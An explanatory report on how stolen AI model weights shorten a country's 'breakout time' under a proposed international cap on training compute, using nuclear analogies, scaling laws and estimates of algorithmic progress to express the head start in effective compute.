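# Stolen model weights measured as a head start in effective compute

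## Model weights, limits on AI training, and breakout time

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that a computer adjusts while training it. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, have hundreds of billions to trillions of weights, which hold nearly everything that the training achieved. Anyone with the weights and enough suitable chips can run the model. A thief who copies the weights therefore skips the training and gains a head start over someone who has to continue from a weaker model. Researchers who design international limits on AI development want to know how large that head start is, because it shortens the time a country would need to break the limits. They express it first as an amount of computation and then as a number of months.

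Training begins with random weights. The training program gives the model a passage of text, the model predicts what comes next, and the program calculates which small change to each weight would have improved the prediction. It makes those changes and moves on to another passage. Over trillions of words, this stage, called pretraining, produces a model that can continue almost any text but does not yet follow instructions well. Post-training then adjusts the same weights further, without making the file that stores them any larger. Developers supply examples of good answers, or they use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts thousands of programming and mathematics problems and the training strengthens whatever led to correct solutions.

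Developers measure the computation used in training in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single addition or multiplication. Chips differ in speed, so analysts use Nvidia's H100, a data-center chip, as a common yardstick. It performs up to 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and an H100-equivalent is any quantity of other chips with the same speed. The research group Epoch AI puts the largest known training run, for xAI's model Grok 4, at about 5×10^26 FLOP (a 5 followed by 26 zeros). A single H100 at its full rated speed would need some 16,000 years for that, and 100,000 of them would need about two months. Copying a trained model doesn't require repeating this computation. A trillion weights at one byte each take up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and the copy works exactly as well as the original.

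### Breakout time

The term breakout time comes from nuclear diplomacy, where it means how long a country would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Natural uranium contains less than one percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Gas centrifuges raise that share step by step, to about 90 percent for weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, uses 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium as its reference quantity for one bomb.

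In April 2015 Iran's breakout time was two to three months. The negotiators of that year's nuclear deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, agreed on limits that would extend it to at least one year for at least ten years, according to the White House's *Parameters for a Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. The limits covered both quantities that determine breakout time, the rate of enrichment and the stock of uranium already enriched. Iran would cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to 6,104, all of the oldest type, and use only 5,060 of them for enrichment. It would also cut its stock of low-enriched uranium from about 10,000 kilograms to 300.

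A stockpile of enriched uranium shortens breakout time by more than its weight suggests. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020) explains that enriching uranium to 20 percent takes about 90 percent of the effort needed to reach weapons grade. Most of the work comes early because natural uranium contains roughly 140 kilograms of other material for each kilogram of uranium-235, while 20 percent uranium contains only four. Before an interim agreement in 2013, Iran had about 200 kilograms of uranium gas enriched to 20 percent, nearly enough for one bomb after further enrichment, and this was a major reason its breakout time was so short. Stolen model weights are similar to this stockpile because they result from work someone else has already done, while chips, like centrifuges, limit how fast new work can proceed.

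Jon Wolfsthal, who served on President Obama's National Security Council, wrote in 2022 that the aim of a one-year breakout time was to leave enough time "to generate an international response" to an Iranian move towards a weapon (quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production*, 2026). Breakout time therefore has to be compared with the time others need to notice a violation and act on it. Suppose, for example, that inspectors would take two months to spot a breach and governments another six to agree on a response and carry it out. A breakout time of twelve months would leave four to spare. If the violator first stole a model that saved it five months of training, it would finish in seven months, one month before anyone could stop it. If inspectors noticed within days, governments could still act in time, but with less than a month to spare. In *Agreements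 Have a Clock* (2026), a formal model of an AI pause, the monitoring needed to deter a breakout is inversely proportional to the window the violator needs, so halving the window doubles the monitoring.

The Iranian case also shows what breakout time leaves out. The one-year estimate assumed that Iran would use its declared plants, but American officials long thought it more likely to use secret ones, which the Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations* calls "sneak-out". The estimate also covered only the uranium. American intelligence estimated at the time that building the device would take about another year, although Iran could have done both at once. Breakout time also measures capacity rather than intent. The United States left the deal in 2018, Iran began to exceed the deal's limits in 2019, and by June 2020 estimates had fallen to three to six months, but the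 State Department still saw no decision to build a bomb. By May 2025 the Defense Intelligence Agency put breakout time at "probably less than one week". Israel and the United States carried out airstrikes in June 2025 and February 2026.

According to the Congressional Research Service, State Department officials judged that even a full return to the deal's limits would not have restored the one-year margin, because Iran had meanwhile learned to run better centrifuges. This bears directly on AI, because restoring limits on machines and stocks does not erase experience.

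### A draft agreement with numerical caps

Governments have not agreed on any cap on AI training, but researchers have drafted one in treaty language. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop progress towards AI far beyond human ability. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit whose researchers consider such AI a likely cause of human extinction. They would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they limit the FLOP used in training instead.

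| Size of training run | Rule in the draft | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or oversight | Up to 7.3 days |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, approval by American and Chinese inspectors on site, monitoring | 7.3 days to 2 years |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Ban | More than 2 years |

(A separate, lower limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to further training of models that already existed when the agreement began.)

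The times in the last column assume that the chips work with 8-bit numbers, which doubles their speed, and spend half their capacity on useful work. These times explain why the draft would require any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents to be in a declared facility under inspection. A violator who stayed within that limit would need two years to reach the ban's threshold. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so nearly all private owners would fall below the limit. The limit also depends on what inspectors can find. According to the draft, a data center with 100,000 chips is easy to locate, it is unclear whether one with 1,000 is, and finding one with fewer than 100 is expected to be seriously difficult. A limit of 16 is already hard to enforce, and the draft leaves open whether to lower it to 8.

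These caps are low compared with the computation used to train existing models. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, took about 3×10^24. Grok 4 took about 500 times the cap, and 16 H100s working as in the table would need about a thousand years to match it. Even that figure is probably out of date as a measure of the frontier, since developers disclose little and Epoch AI finds that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Anyone who steals a leading model under such an agreement immediately has a model that no permitted training run could produce.

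The thief gains only the difference between the stolen model and the best one it could have had anyway, its baseline model. This is less than the full 5×10^26 FLOP, because some openly released models are also above the cap and the thief could have used one for free. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can recall those models. A raw FLOP count can also understate the gain, because training methods improve. By the estimate Scher and colleagues cite, the computation needed for a given level of ability has fallen about threefold each year. A cap that is safe today would therefore allow more capable models over time, so the draft also bans much research on better training methods. Analysts who compare models from different years have to correct for improvements in training methods, and the corrected quantity is effective compute.

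The draft's most contestable choice is to leave existing chips in place. Lee (2025) calculated how much computing one site could do in a month in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, so twenty such runs come to more than 200 times the draft's cap. A government that openly expelled the inspectors and seized a site of that size would need two and a half months or less to match the compute used to train Grok 4. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this objection, and write that a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild if the world dismantled its AI chips and the factories that make them. They judge that giving up every useful application would be too great a loss, and they rely on inspection and the threat of force to make up for the shorter breakout time.

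Whether that works depends on how fast the response is, and the draft sets specific deadlines. A country must admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours of a call for a "challenge inspection", answer another party's formal concern within five days, and update its register of clusters every 90 days. A party that wants to leave must give twelve months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters in the meantime. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the source of the draft's procedure for formal concerns, allows ten days for an answer and requires only 90 days' notice of withdrawal. However, a challenge inspection needs the consensus of the Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China, so as the text stands either of them could block an inspection on its own soil. The other would then have to rely on its own intelligence services and on the sanctions, sabotage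 or strikes that the draft permits as a last resort. A notice period also doesn't bind a government that simply stops complying. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites the American exit from the Iran deal as an example of how easily a change in domestic priorities can end a flexible arrangement.

### How a stolen model differs from stolen uranium

Much of the IAEA's work is tracking declared nuclear material from plant to plant, and a shortfall of a few kilograms is grounds for alarm. Copying a model's weights creates no shortfall, because the owner still has the original and goes on using it. Other parties may therefore go on believing in a breakout time that the theft has already shortened. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) compares chips to centrifuges and training to enrichment, but finds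 no obvious nuclear parallel to the release of model weights. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains that weights, unlike fissile material, face no physical obstacle to copying and distribution. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of such comparisons, infers that released weights could undermine controls that rely on hardware.

Nobody can reverse the loss of model weights, either. After the interim agreement of 2013, Iran diluted or converted its 20 percent uranium, and inspectors could confirm that the material was gone. If a thief deletes a model in front of inspectors, they still can't rule out other copies, including any the thief has passed to an ally. Weights resemble a bomb design in that both are information and easy to copy. But a state with a design still has to enrich uranium, and Sastry and colleagues point out that access to designs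 has often not been enough for a country to get the bomb. A thief with model weights already has the product of training, which is the expensive step.

AI capability also does not add up the way kilograms do. Two 12.5-kilogram lots of highly enriched uranium from different plants make 25 kilograms, but five hundred models trained with 10^24 FLOP each do not add up to the capability of one Grok 4. A second copy of a stolen model lets a holder with enough chips run more of it at once, but does not make the model more capable. A thief who takes comparable models from two companies gains little more than the better one. Analysts therefore cannot calculate a breakout time by adding up thefts, as they can with uranium shipments.

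The endpoint is also uncertain, especially for AI. Twenty-five kilograms is a conventional figure, and an experienced weapons state can manage with less, but it is close enough to plan around. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous abilities, and they set their cap low for that reason. They also expect that AI able to automate AI research could set off a feedback loop in which each model speeds up work on the next, whereas enriched uranium does not speed up centrifuges. A thief with a strong enough model would save the compute used to train it and also make faster progress afterwards. Counting only the FLOP saved would miss this faster progress.

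## Effective compute and how it is measured

Two developers can spend the same number of FLOP and end up with very different models, because one of them has a better network design, cleaner data or a better procedure for adjusting the weights. Effective compute corrects for this with a simple product:

E = A × C

C is the FLOP spent on training. A is algorithmic efficiency, the number of FLOP a reference recipe would need to match one FLOP of the developer's recipe. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^25 FLOP, and the reference recipe would have needed 3×10^25 to produce an equally good one. Then A is 3 and effective compute, E, is 3×10^25 FLOP. The reference recipe has an A of 1.

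Outsiders can often estimate C from the number of chips a developer used and how long the run lasted. They have no such direct evidence for A, so they infer it by comparing models' performance. The usual measure for pretraining is loss, which Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model sees the first three words and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). The tester takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to "chocolate", does the same for every token in a test text, and averages the results. The loss would be 0.69 if the model gave every correct token a probability of 50 percent, and 0.11 if it gave them all 90 percent. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so OpenAI's term "log-perplexity" means the same as loss.

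### Estimating A from scaling laws

Loss falls in a regular way as developers enlarge a model and its training data. Researchers at DeepMind fitted this formula in 2022:

L = L₀ + a/N^α + b/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training data. L₀ is the loss that no model can get below, because language is partly unpredictable. The term with a and α is the error due to the model's finite size, and the term with b and β is the error due to the finite amount of data. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so the total number of operations, C, is roughly 6ND.

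The formula describes one recipe. To measure how recipes improve, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, assumed that better recipes make each weight and each token count for more, at a steady exponential rate:

N_eff = N × e^(g_N × t) and D_eff = D × e^(g_D × t)

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and g_N and g_D are the yearly growth rates for weights and data. They put N_eff and D_eff into the loss formula in place of N and D. The formula then predicts a model's loss from its size, its data and its publication date, and fitting it to real models gives the two growth rates. Multiplying the effective quantities gives effective compute:

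E = 6 × N_eff × D_eff = C × e^((g_N + g_D) × t)

So A is e^((g_N + g_D) × t), and it doubles every ln 2/(g_N + g_D) years. If better recipes doubled the value of each weight every 24 months and the value of each token every 12 months, A would double every 8 months.

Ho and colleagues, most of them at Epoch AI, collected more than 400 language models from about 200 papers and their own tests. They had the necessary details for 231 of the models, which were published between 2012 and 2023 and span eight orders of magnitude of training compute. Loss was measured on Wikipedia articles and on the Penn Treebank, an older collection of English text. They used at most three models from each paper, and chose among about 90 versions of the formula by checking how well each predicted the loss of models that were not used to fit it.

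Their median estimate is that A doubled every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At that rate, A grew by a factor of 2.7 a year, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3. The median is close to the threefold yearly fall in required compute that Scher and colleagues cite for their draft agreement.

The uncertainty grows very large over long periods. Ho and colleagues extrapolate to an algorithmic gain of about 22,000 times between 2014 and 2023. Nine years at the median rate would give about 7,400 times, and the two ends of the interval would give about 190 and 17 million. They caution that no pair of models in their data shows a gain of even 10,000 times. Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same years, so they estimate that scaling contributed more to better prediction than algorithms did.

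The estimates are uncertain partly because developers adopted better recipes at the same time as they bought more chips, so it is hard to separate their effects statistically. Whitfill argued in 2025 that correcting for this could cut the estimated progress by about a factor of ten. The fit also counts better data as better algorithms. This is consistent with the definition of effective compute used here, which treats data as part of the recipe, but it means A measures more than algorithmic improvements. Loss measures only pretraining, so these estimates leave out gains from post-training.

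### Using benchmark scores instead of loss

Predicting Wikipedia articles is a long way from the abilities an agreement would try to limit. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, come closer, but each is useful only briefly: early models score near zero on it and later ones near 100 percent. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined many benchmarks into a single scale with this formula:

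score of model m on benchmark b = σ(k_b × (c_m − d_b))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100 percent, c_m is the model's capability, d_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and k_b sets how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. With k_b at 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73 percent. Because many models have taken several of the same benchmarks, the fit can compare two models that never took the same test.

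In one analysis of 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, the best models gained 0.55 units of capability a year (interval 0.45 to 0.67), about the distance between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Epoch AI uses the same method, on a different scale, for its regularly updated Epoch Capabilities Index.

Analysts can then measure algorithmic progress using capability instead of loss, by estimating how much less compute later models need to reach a given score. The resulting rate was higher than earlier estimates, though broadly consistent with them. A higher rate is unsurprising, because benchmark scores also reflect post-training.

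### Gains that appear only at large scale

Ho and colleagues' 2024 formula assumes that a better recipe multiplies the value of every FLOP by the same factor in small and huge runs. Versions in which the exponents changed fitted their data nearly as well, so their evidence could not show whether the factor depends on the size of the run. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran experiments instead in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*.

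Researchers took a small, modern Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and swapped its components one at a time for older versions. Each time, they measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most swaps raised the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The combined improvement over an LSTM, the leading design before the Transformer was introduced in 2017, was 7.9 times. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Adding published estimates for better data, better tokenizers and mixture-of-experts designs (which use only part of the network for each token) brought the total to about 76, far short of 22,000.

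Much of the missing gain appeared when they trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes, from about 1.6 million weights to between 20 and 30 million. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly poor level of performance, 29 times as much to reach a better level, and about 77 times as much at the compute budgets typical of 2017.

Suppose the loss above the floor is a₁/C^s₁ for an old recipe and a₂/C^s₂ for a new one. To reach the same loss, the old recipe needs a multiple of the new one's compute that is proportional to C^(1 − s₁/s₂), where C is the old recipe's compute. If the exponents are equal, the multiple is constant and A is a single number. If s₁ is 0.08 and s₂ is 0.10, the multiple rises by a factor of 1.6 with every tenfold increase in C, and by a factor of 16 over a millionfold increase.

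Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3×10^22 FLOP, which they take as typical of notable models in 2023. At that scale, switching from LSTMs to early Transformers multiplies effective compute by 352. A better rule for dividing compute between model size and data, published with the 2022 scaling law, adds a further factor of 3.7. Both gains grow with scale. Smaller changes, whose gains are the same at any scale, bring the total to a factor of about 3,360. Measured in logarithms, the two gains that grow with scale make up 88 percent of the total.

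They think compute may explain much of what looked like steady progress over time. Training budgets for notable models have grown about fourfold a year. If a design's advantage grows with budget, measured efficiency rises each year even without new inventions.

This has consequences for anyone with few chips. At 10^16 FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues put the whole decade's algorithmic progress at perhaps 20 times, less than the 32 times that Moore's law would give in ten years. A small developer can read the same papers as a large one and still get much less out of them. It will also struggle to find the next big improvement, because a design that pays off only at 10^25 FLOP may look useless in a small test. Limits on compute would therefore slow algorithmic progress as well, and an analyst who gives a covert project the value of A measured in a leading company's largest runs will overrate it.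 (Stolen weights are an exception, since they already contain the gains of a large run.)

The draft agreement's lowest threshold would allow 10^22 FLOP without approval or oversight, but the extrapolation already gives gains in the thousands at that scale. A cap there would deny a violator any further gains that recent designs make between 10^22 and 10^26 FLOP, a range these experiments did not reach.

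The extrapolation is shaky because it stretches results from tiny models across several orders of magnitude and is sensitive to the exponent for LSTMs, which few people have tried to scale well. Researchers long believed that SGD, a simple procedure for adjusting weights, was much worse for Transformers than the alternative, Adam, until careful tuning nearly closed the gap. Better-tuned LSTMs might similarly reduce the 352. The experiments also left out data, which appears to matter a great deal.

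Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured pretraining progress directly. They took a published model recipe and a public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models using different combinations of the two with up to 10^19 FLOP. The 2019 text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 text came from scrapes of the whole web, filtered by a program trained to predict which pages improve a model.

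Over the six years, better data cut the compute needed for a given benchmark score by a factor of 12, and better model recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they cut it by a factor of about 44, or 1.9 per year. Patel and Han doubt that the data gains would be as large in big models, which have more capacity to learn from mediocre text. They also think model research was valuable mainly because it made larger training runs possible, by preventing training failures and fitting the work onto more chips. In the formula E = A × C, such advances raise the C a developer can use and may leave A unchanged.

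### The loss records of November and December 2026

All these estimates use public models, the newest from 2025. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI published the loss of its own pretrained models in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post by its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026). Pachocki proposes loss as a shared measure on which developers could base common safety limits. The models were tested on code from OpenAI's own codebase, which they had not trained on. Aubard (2026), in *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes*, reports approximate losses of 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for an unnamed model.

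*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, covers 13 models. Their loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Under scaling laws, each doubling of effective compute removes a fixed fraction of the loss above the floor, so steady growth in effective compute should bring smaller and smaller reductions. If the measurements are sound, effective compute in OpenAI's pretraining has grown much faster in 2026 than before.

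It is hard to say how much faster, because converting loss to effective compute requires the floor and the exponent for OpenAI's test text. Gundlach and colleagues quote exponents between about 0.09 and 0.15 for Transformers. The table shows how much effective compute would have to grow to lower the loss from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 under different assumptions.

| Assumed floor L₀ | With an exponent of 0.10 | With an exponent of 0.15 |
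|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 times | 3 times |
| 0.5 | 95 times | 21 times |

At the 2024 study's median rate, A alone would have grown about 30-fold in the roughly three and a half years after GPT-4. So the same record is compatible with effective compute growing much slower or much faster than that old trend.

Even a precise figure for E would not give A without C, the training compute. Raschka would like to see the same chart plotted against training FLOP, which would supply C. Without it, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether a lower loss came from a better recipe or a bigger run. Flat loss is equally ambiguous. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. If OpenAI had trained GPT-5.2's base model with a tenth of GPT-4's compute, A would have risen tenfold without any change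 in the chart.

*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, attributes the sudden drop to OpenAI fixing a problem that had kept it from scaling up its pretraining for two years. When OpenAI solved the problem in early 2026, the post argues, it could apply two years of accumulated research and a large stock of unused compute at once. If so, A may have grown at an ordinary pace throughout, even though the results all arrived within a few months. This explanation fits the public record at least as well as a sudden speed-up in research does, and the loss data alone cannot distinguish the two.

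*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) uses invented numbers to show how to calculate a gain in effective compute. A company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3×10^25 FLOP in 2026. It works out that the 2025 recipe would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the 2026 model, a gain of about 3.3 times. That figure includes any advantage the new recipe gains from the larger run. To remove this advantage, the company also trains a model with the 2026 recipe and only 10^25 FLOP. The old recipe would have needed 2.5×10^25 FLOP to match that model, a gain of 2.5 times. Davidson thinks the correction is small for companies that measure every few months, because their compute grows only modestly between measurements. The correction could be large when comparing a leading company with a covert project that has a thousandth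 of its compute.

The loss figures may also be unreliable. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it is not clear that the record corrects for this. Losses per token are not directly comparable across tokenizers, because longer tokens are harder to predict. OpenAI acknowledges that the test text is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may be an artifact of measurement. Ord also noted that recent models train more heavily on code, which could make them look better on a test made of code.

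In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tested the objection about code on openly released models, using web and miscellaneous text as well as code. The choice of text made little difference to the main result. This is somewhat reassuring about OpenAI's test, but it does not replace a second test on OpenAI's own models.

On December 4, 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published a loss curve for Anthropic's models, which also falls over time. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) stresses that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. Ivanov's main result, from a comparison of 19 open-weight reasoning models, is that models released a year later scored 6.9 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index at the same loss. That is 52 percent of the yearly gain of the best open models (interval 35 to 75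 percent). If the same holds for closed models, a value of A taken from loss misses about half of the progress.

The two kinds of measure show progress speeding up at different times. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, when OpenAI's loss was nearly flat. In 2026, the loss broke from its trend, but the index did not break from its trend again. Researchers at METR have suggested that models differ in how well they use additional output, such as long written reasoning, so a better pretrained model need not score proportionally higher. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a note that had less review than its full reports.

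The 2026 evidence therefore gives good reason to think that the leading developers' effective compute has been growing quickly, but it provides no new figure for the growth of A. An analyst who needs one still has to start from the 2024 estimate of 2.7 times a year, account for its wide uncertainty interval, and allow for faster growth at the frontier.

### Why one model has several effective-compute figures

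The published rates differ partly because they answer different questions.

| Estimate | Compared with | Measure of performance | Growth of A per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2012–2023 | Earlier recipes, any scale | Loss on Wikipedia and Penn Treebank | 2.7 times (1.8 to 6.3) |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2012–2023 | LSTM, at each year's typical budget | Loss on web text, extrapolated | 2.1 times |
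| Gundlach and colleagues, mixture-of-experts Transformers | LSTM | Loss on web text, extrapolated | 1.6 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues, the same Transformers | Transformer without mixture of experts | Published estimates | No growth |
| Patel and Han, 2019–2025 | 2019 recipe and data, at 10^19 FLOP | Ten easy benchmarks | 1.9 times |

The third and fourth rows describe the same sequence of models. Their advantage over an LSTM grows by 63 percent a year, because each new model is larger and the LSTM falls further behind with size. Their advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays at a factor of two. Both figures are correct, but only the second measures the recipe's advantage over the one competitors would actually use.

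When gains depend on scale, changing the reference changes the ratio between two models' effective compute. If every gain were the same at every scale, the change would multiply all the figures by one factor and leave the ratios alone, like converting miles to kilometers. In another of Davidson's invented examples, mixture of experts multiplies effective compute by 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP and by 4 at 10^25. If two models use it, one trained at each size, the larger has 100,000 times the effective compute of the smaller when the reference is a mixture-of-experts recipe, and about 364,000 times when it is an ordinary Transformer.

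A also depends on the level of performance at which the models are compared. Relative to an LSTM, a Transformer's A is 7.9 at one loss and 29 at a lower one, so A has no definite value until that level is specified. At the frontier, the comparison can become impossible to check. Nobody has trained an LSTM to the level of a 2026 model, and nobody will, so the FLOP it would need can only be estimated.

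Two models can rank in a different order depending on the test. GPT-4o and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 have roughly the same pretraining loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. This means o3 has about as much effective compute as GPT-4o when measured by loss, but far more when measured by benchmarks. Benchmarks also disagree with one another. In the benchmark study of 2025, Anthropic's Claude models did better on a programming test than their overall capability predicted and worse on a test with images, while Google's Gemini models did the reverse. In Ivanov's extreme example of how loss can mislead, a model that never produces the letter Z could be arbitrarily capable but has infinite perplexity, because it gives some correct tokens a probability of zero.

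For a breakout estimate, it makes sense to measure effective compute relative to the training recipe the violator would otherwise use, at a scale its own chips can reach, and to test for the ability the agreement is meant to prevent. Published rates of algorithmic progress are rarely based on that reference or that test, so an analyst who uses a published rate should carry its full uncertainty interval through the calculation.

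## What the thief no longer has to pay for

A developer that finishes a model has paid for the training run, the experiments and failed runs before it, and the people who worked out the recipe. A thief who copies the weights avoids only some of these costs.

| What the developer paid for | What a thief with only the weights still has to pay |
|---|---|
| The FLOP of the training run | Nothing |
| Algorithmic progress built into the model | Nothing |
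| Experiments and failed runs behind the model | Nothing, for this model |
| The recipe for the next model | All of it, unless it leaks some other way |
| Chips to run the model | All of it |

The thief gets the benefits of the developer's algorithmic progress but not the methods behind it. If the developer used unusually clean data and a better procedure for adjusting the weights, the stolen model performs better as a result, but the file contains neither the data nor the procedure. RAND, an American policy research organization, points out that algorithmic insights are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories, while a company can keep its weights on a few guarded servers. If algorithmic efficiency roughly triples each year, the figure RAND gives, a thief whose methods are two years out of date would get about a ninth as much from each FLOP of its next training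 run as it would with current methods.

The price of the stolen file is the computing a thief would need to train an equally good model with its own recipe. The two models are equally good when their effective compute is the same:

A_thief × C_thief = A_victim × C_stolen

Dividing by A_thief gives the price in the thief's own FLOP:

C_thief = C_stolen × (A_victim / A_thief)

Suppose the victim trained its model with 5×10^27 FLOP and the thief's recipe is one third as efficient. The thief would have needed 1.5×10^28 FLOP to train an equivalent model. If the thief had the better recipe, it would have needed less compute than the victim used. Because some recipes are more efficient only in large runs, the ratio has to compare the two recipes at the stolen model's scale. A covert project that has only trained small models may not know how efficient its own recipe is at 10^28 FLOP.

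Reproducing a stolen model also gets cheaper as the model ages. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) describes this as the access effect, in which better algorithms and cheaper hardware let more developers reach a given level of performance over time. GPT-3 cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million in cloud computing in 2020, and two years later Mosaic said it could match the model for a tenth of that. If the thief's training recipe became 2.7 times as efficient in a year, reproducing the model in the example would take 5.6×10^27 FLOP instead of 1.5×10^28.

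The formula leaves out experiments. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), AI companies use most of their compute on experiments, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) spend much more on them than on final training runs. A thief who had to train an equivalent model would rarely get it right the first time, so the formula understates what the theft saves. It is hard to say by how much, because a company's experiments for one model also help with the next.

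### The baseline model

The head start is the stolen model's effective compute minus that of the baseline model, the best one the thief could have had anyway:

head start = A_victim × C_stolen − E_baseline

Dividing by A_thief again converts this to the thief's FLOP. If the baseline model has a quarter of the stolen model's effective compute, the saving in the example falls from 1.5×10^28 to about 1.1×10^28 FLOP. This subtraction assumes that the thief could have kept training its baseline model until it matched the stolen one. Developers usually start a larger model from new random weights, so the old model would have saved the thief little, and the full 1.5×10^28 is the better figure. An analyst can use the two figures as a range.

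Raw FLOP can make a theft look far more valuable than it is. xAI released Grok 4, trained with about 5×10^26 FLOP, on July 9, 2025. Sixteen days later Alibaba released a version of Qwen3 that anyone could download, trained with about 4.8×10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI scores Grok 4 at 147.4 on its capability index (interval 145.1 to 149.4) and the Qwen model at 145.3 (141.9 to 148.4). Someone who stole Grok 4 that summer would have had a model trained with about a hundred times as much compute as the free one, but would have had trouble showing that it was better. Epoch AI thinks Grok 4 is probably inefficient for its size, which means a low A_victim in the formula. Benchmarks may also overstate the Qwen model's capability, so the true gap could be wider than about two points.

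A country can get a baseline model by training one itself, downloading open weights, or distilling a rival's model. Its baseline is the best model it can get from these methods, alone or combined. For example, a project can download an open model and then train it on a rival's outputs.

Training one's own model depends mostly on chips. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI together. Epoch AI doubts that companies with much less compute can catch up by inventing better training recipes, since testing an invention also takes compute, and the companies with the most compute produced scaling laws and the first reasoning models. Copying inventions is easier. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months of its release, although little about it was public. DeepSeek-R1 followed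 o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, within months and took about 4×10^24 FLOP to train, while a speculative estimate for o1 is 4×10^25. But a company that learned a rival's recipe on the day of release would still need perhaps three months for a new training run. And under an agreement like the one Scher and colleagues drafted, with a cap of 10^24 FLOP, a country that complied could not train a strong baseline model.

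Open weights would then matter most, because copies already downloaded would survive the agreement and any thief in any country can get them. Epoch AI reported in May that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Future open models may not stay that close. Epoch AI notes that Alibaba has leaned towards closed releases and that Meta has gone back and forth.

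### Distillation as an alternative to theft

In distillation, a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers to many questions. This doesn't require access to the stronger model's weights, and it takes far less text than pretraining, which uses trillions of tokens. Researchers can pass on much of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning ability with about 4 billion tokens of its output.

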